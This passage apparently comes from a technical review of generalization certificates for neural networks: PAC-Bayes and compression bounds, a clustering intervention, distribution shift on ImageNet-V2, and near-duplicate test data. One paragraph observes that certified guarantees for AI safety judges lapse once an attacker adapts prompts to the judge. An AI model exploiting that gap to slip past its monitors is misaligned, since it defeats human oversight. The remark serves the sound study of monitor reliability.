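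This threshold comes mostly from the looseness of the linear bound. Under the binary-KL theorem, the prior only needs to put a probability of about $10^{-390}$ on networks with zero training error to give the same certificate, and the 20-cluster prior easily exceeds that. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to lower the threshold, and their main result does not depend on its size.

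They are right about what remains unexplained, but they understate what a data-independent certificate establishes. If the bound is small for true labels and vacuous for random ones, networks drawn from the prior fit the true labels far more often than they fit random ones. This is a property of the architecture and the data together, and a test set would not reveal it. The bound does not explain why the prior favors such networks. Compression bounds partly explain this, since their priors favor short descriptions, though Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit this insight to the idea of compression and not to PAC-Bayes theory.

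An intervention can test an explanation more directly than a bound can. Göring and colleagues trained networks while destroying the clustering of classes in the last hidden layer. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but generalization disappeared. This supports the view that the clustering helps cause generalization, and the evidence doesn't depend on how tight their certificate is.

### New data from the same source

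Every guarantee described here, including the one from a held-out test, assumes that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If 10% of future inputs come from a different distribution, data from the original one cannot show how many of them the network will get wrong. It could be wrong on all of them, which would raise the limit on its overall error from a certified 3.9% to 13.5%.

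Göring and colleagues did not test whether their certificates extend to a changed distribution, although they present them as doing so. Using features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, they certified an error of at most 23.1% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of images for the same classes, the measured error was 37.5% and the bound was 43.0%. They used labelled images from ImageNet-V2 both to build the nearest-neighbour classifier and to test it, so the second bound is a new certificate for a new classifier.

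The guarantee for Lamb and colleagues' safety judges can cover adversarial prompts, as long as the prompts in deployment come from the same distribution that was certified. An attacker who studies the judge and adapts to it changes that distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The examples must also be independent. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images consists of ten slightly altered copies of each of 1,000 originals. The safe calculation uses $m = 1{,}000$. For an observed error of 3.4%, this raises the bound from 3.9% to 5.1%. Near-duplicates in a training set also inflate $n$ in a PAC-Bayes bound.
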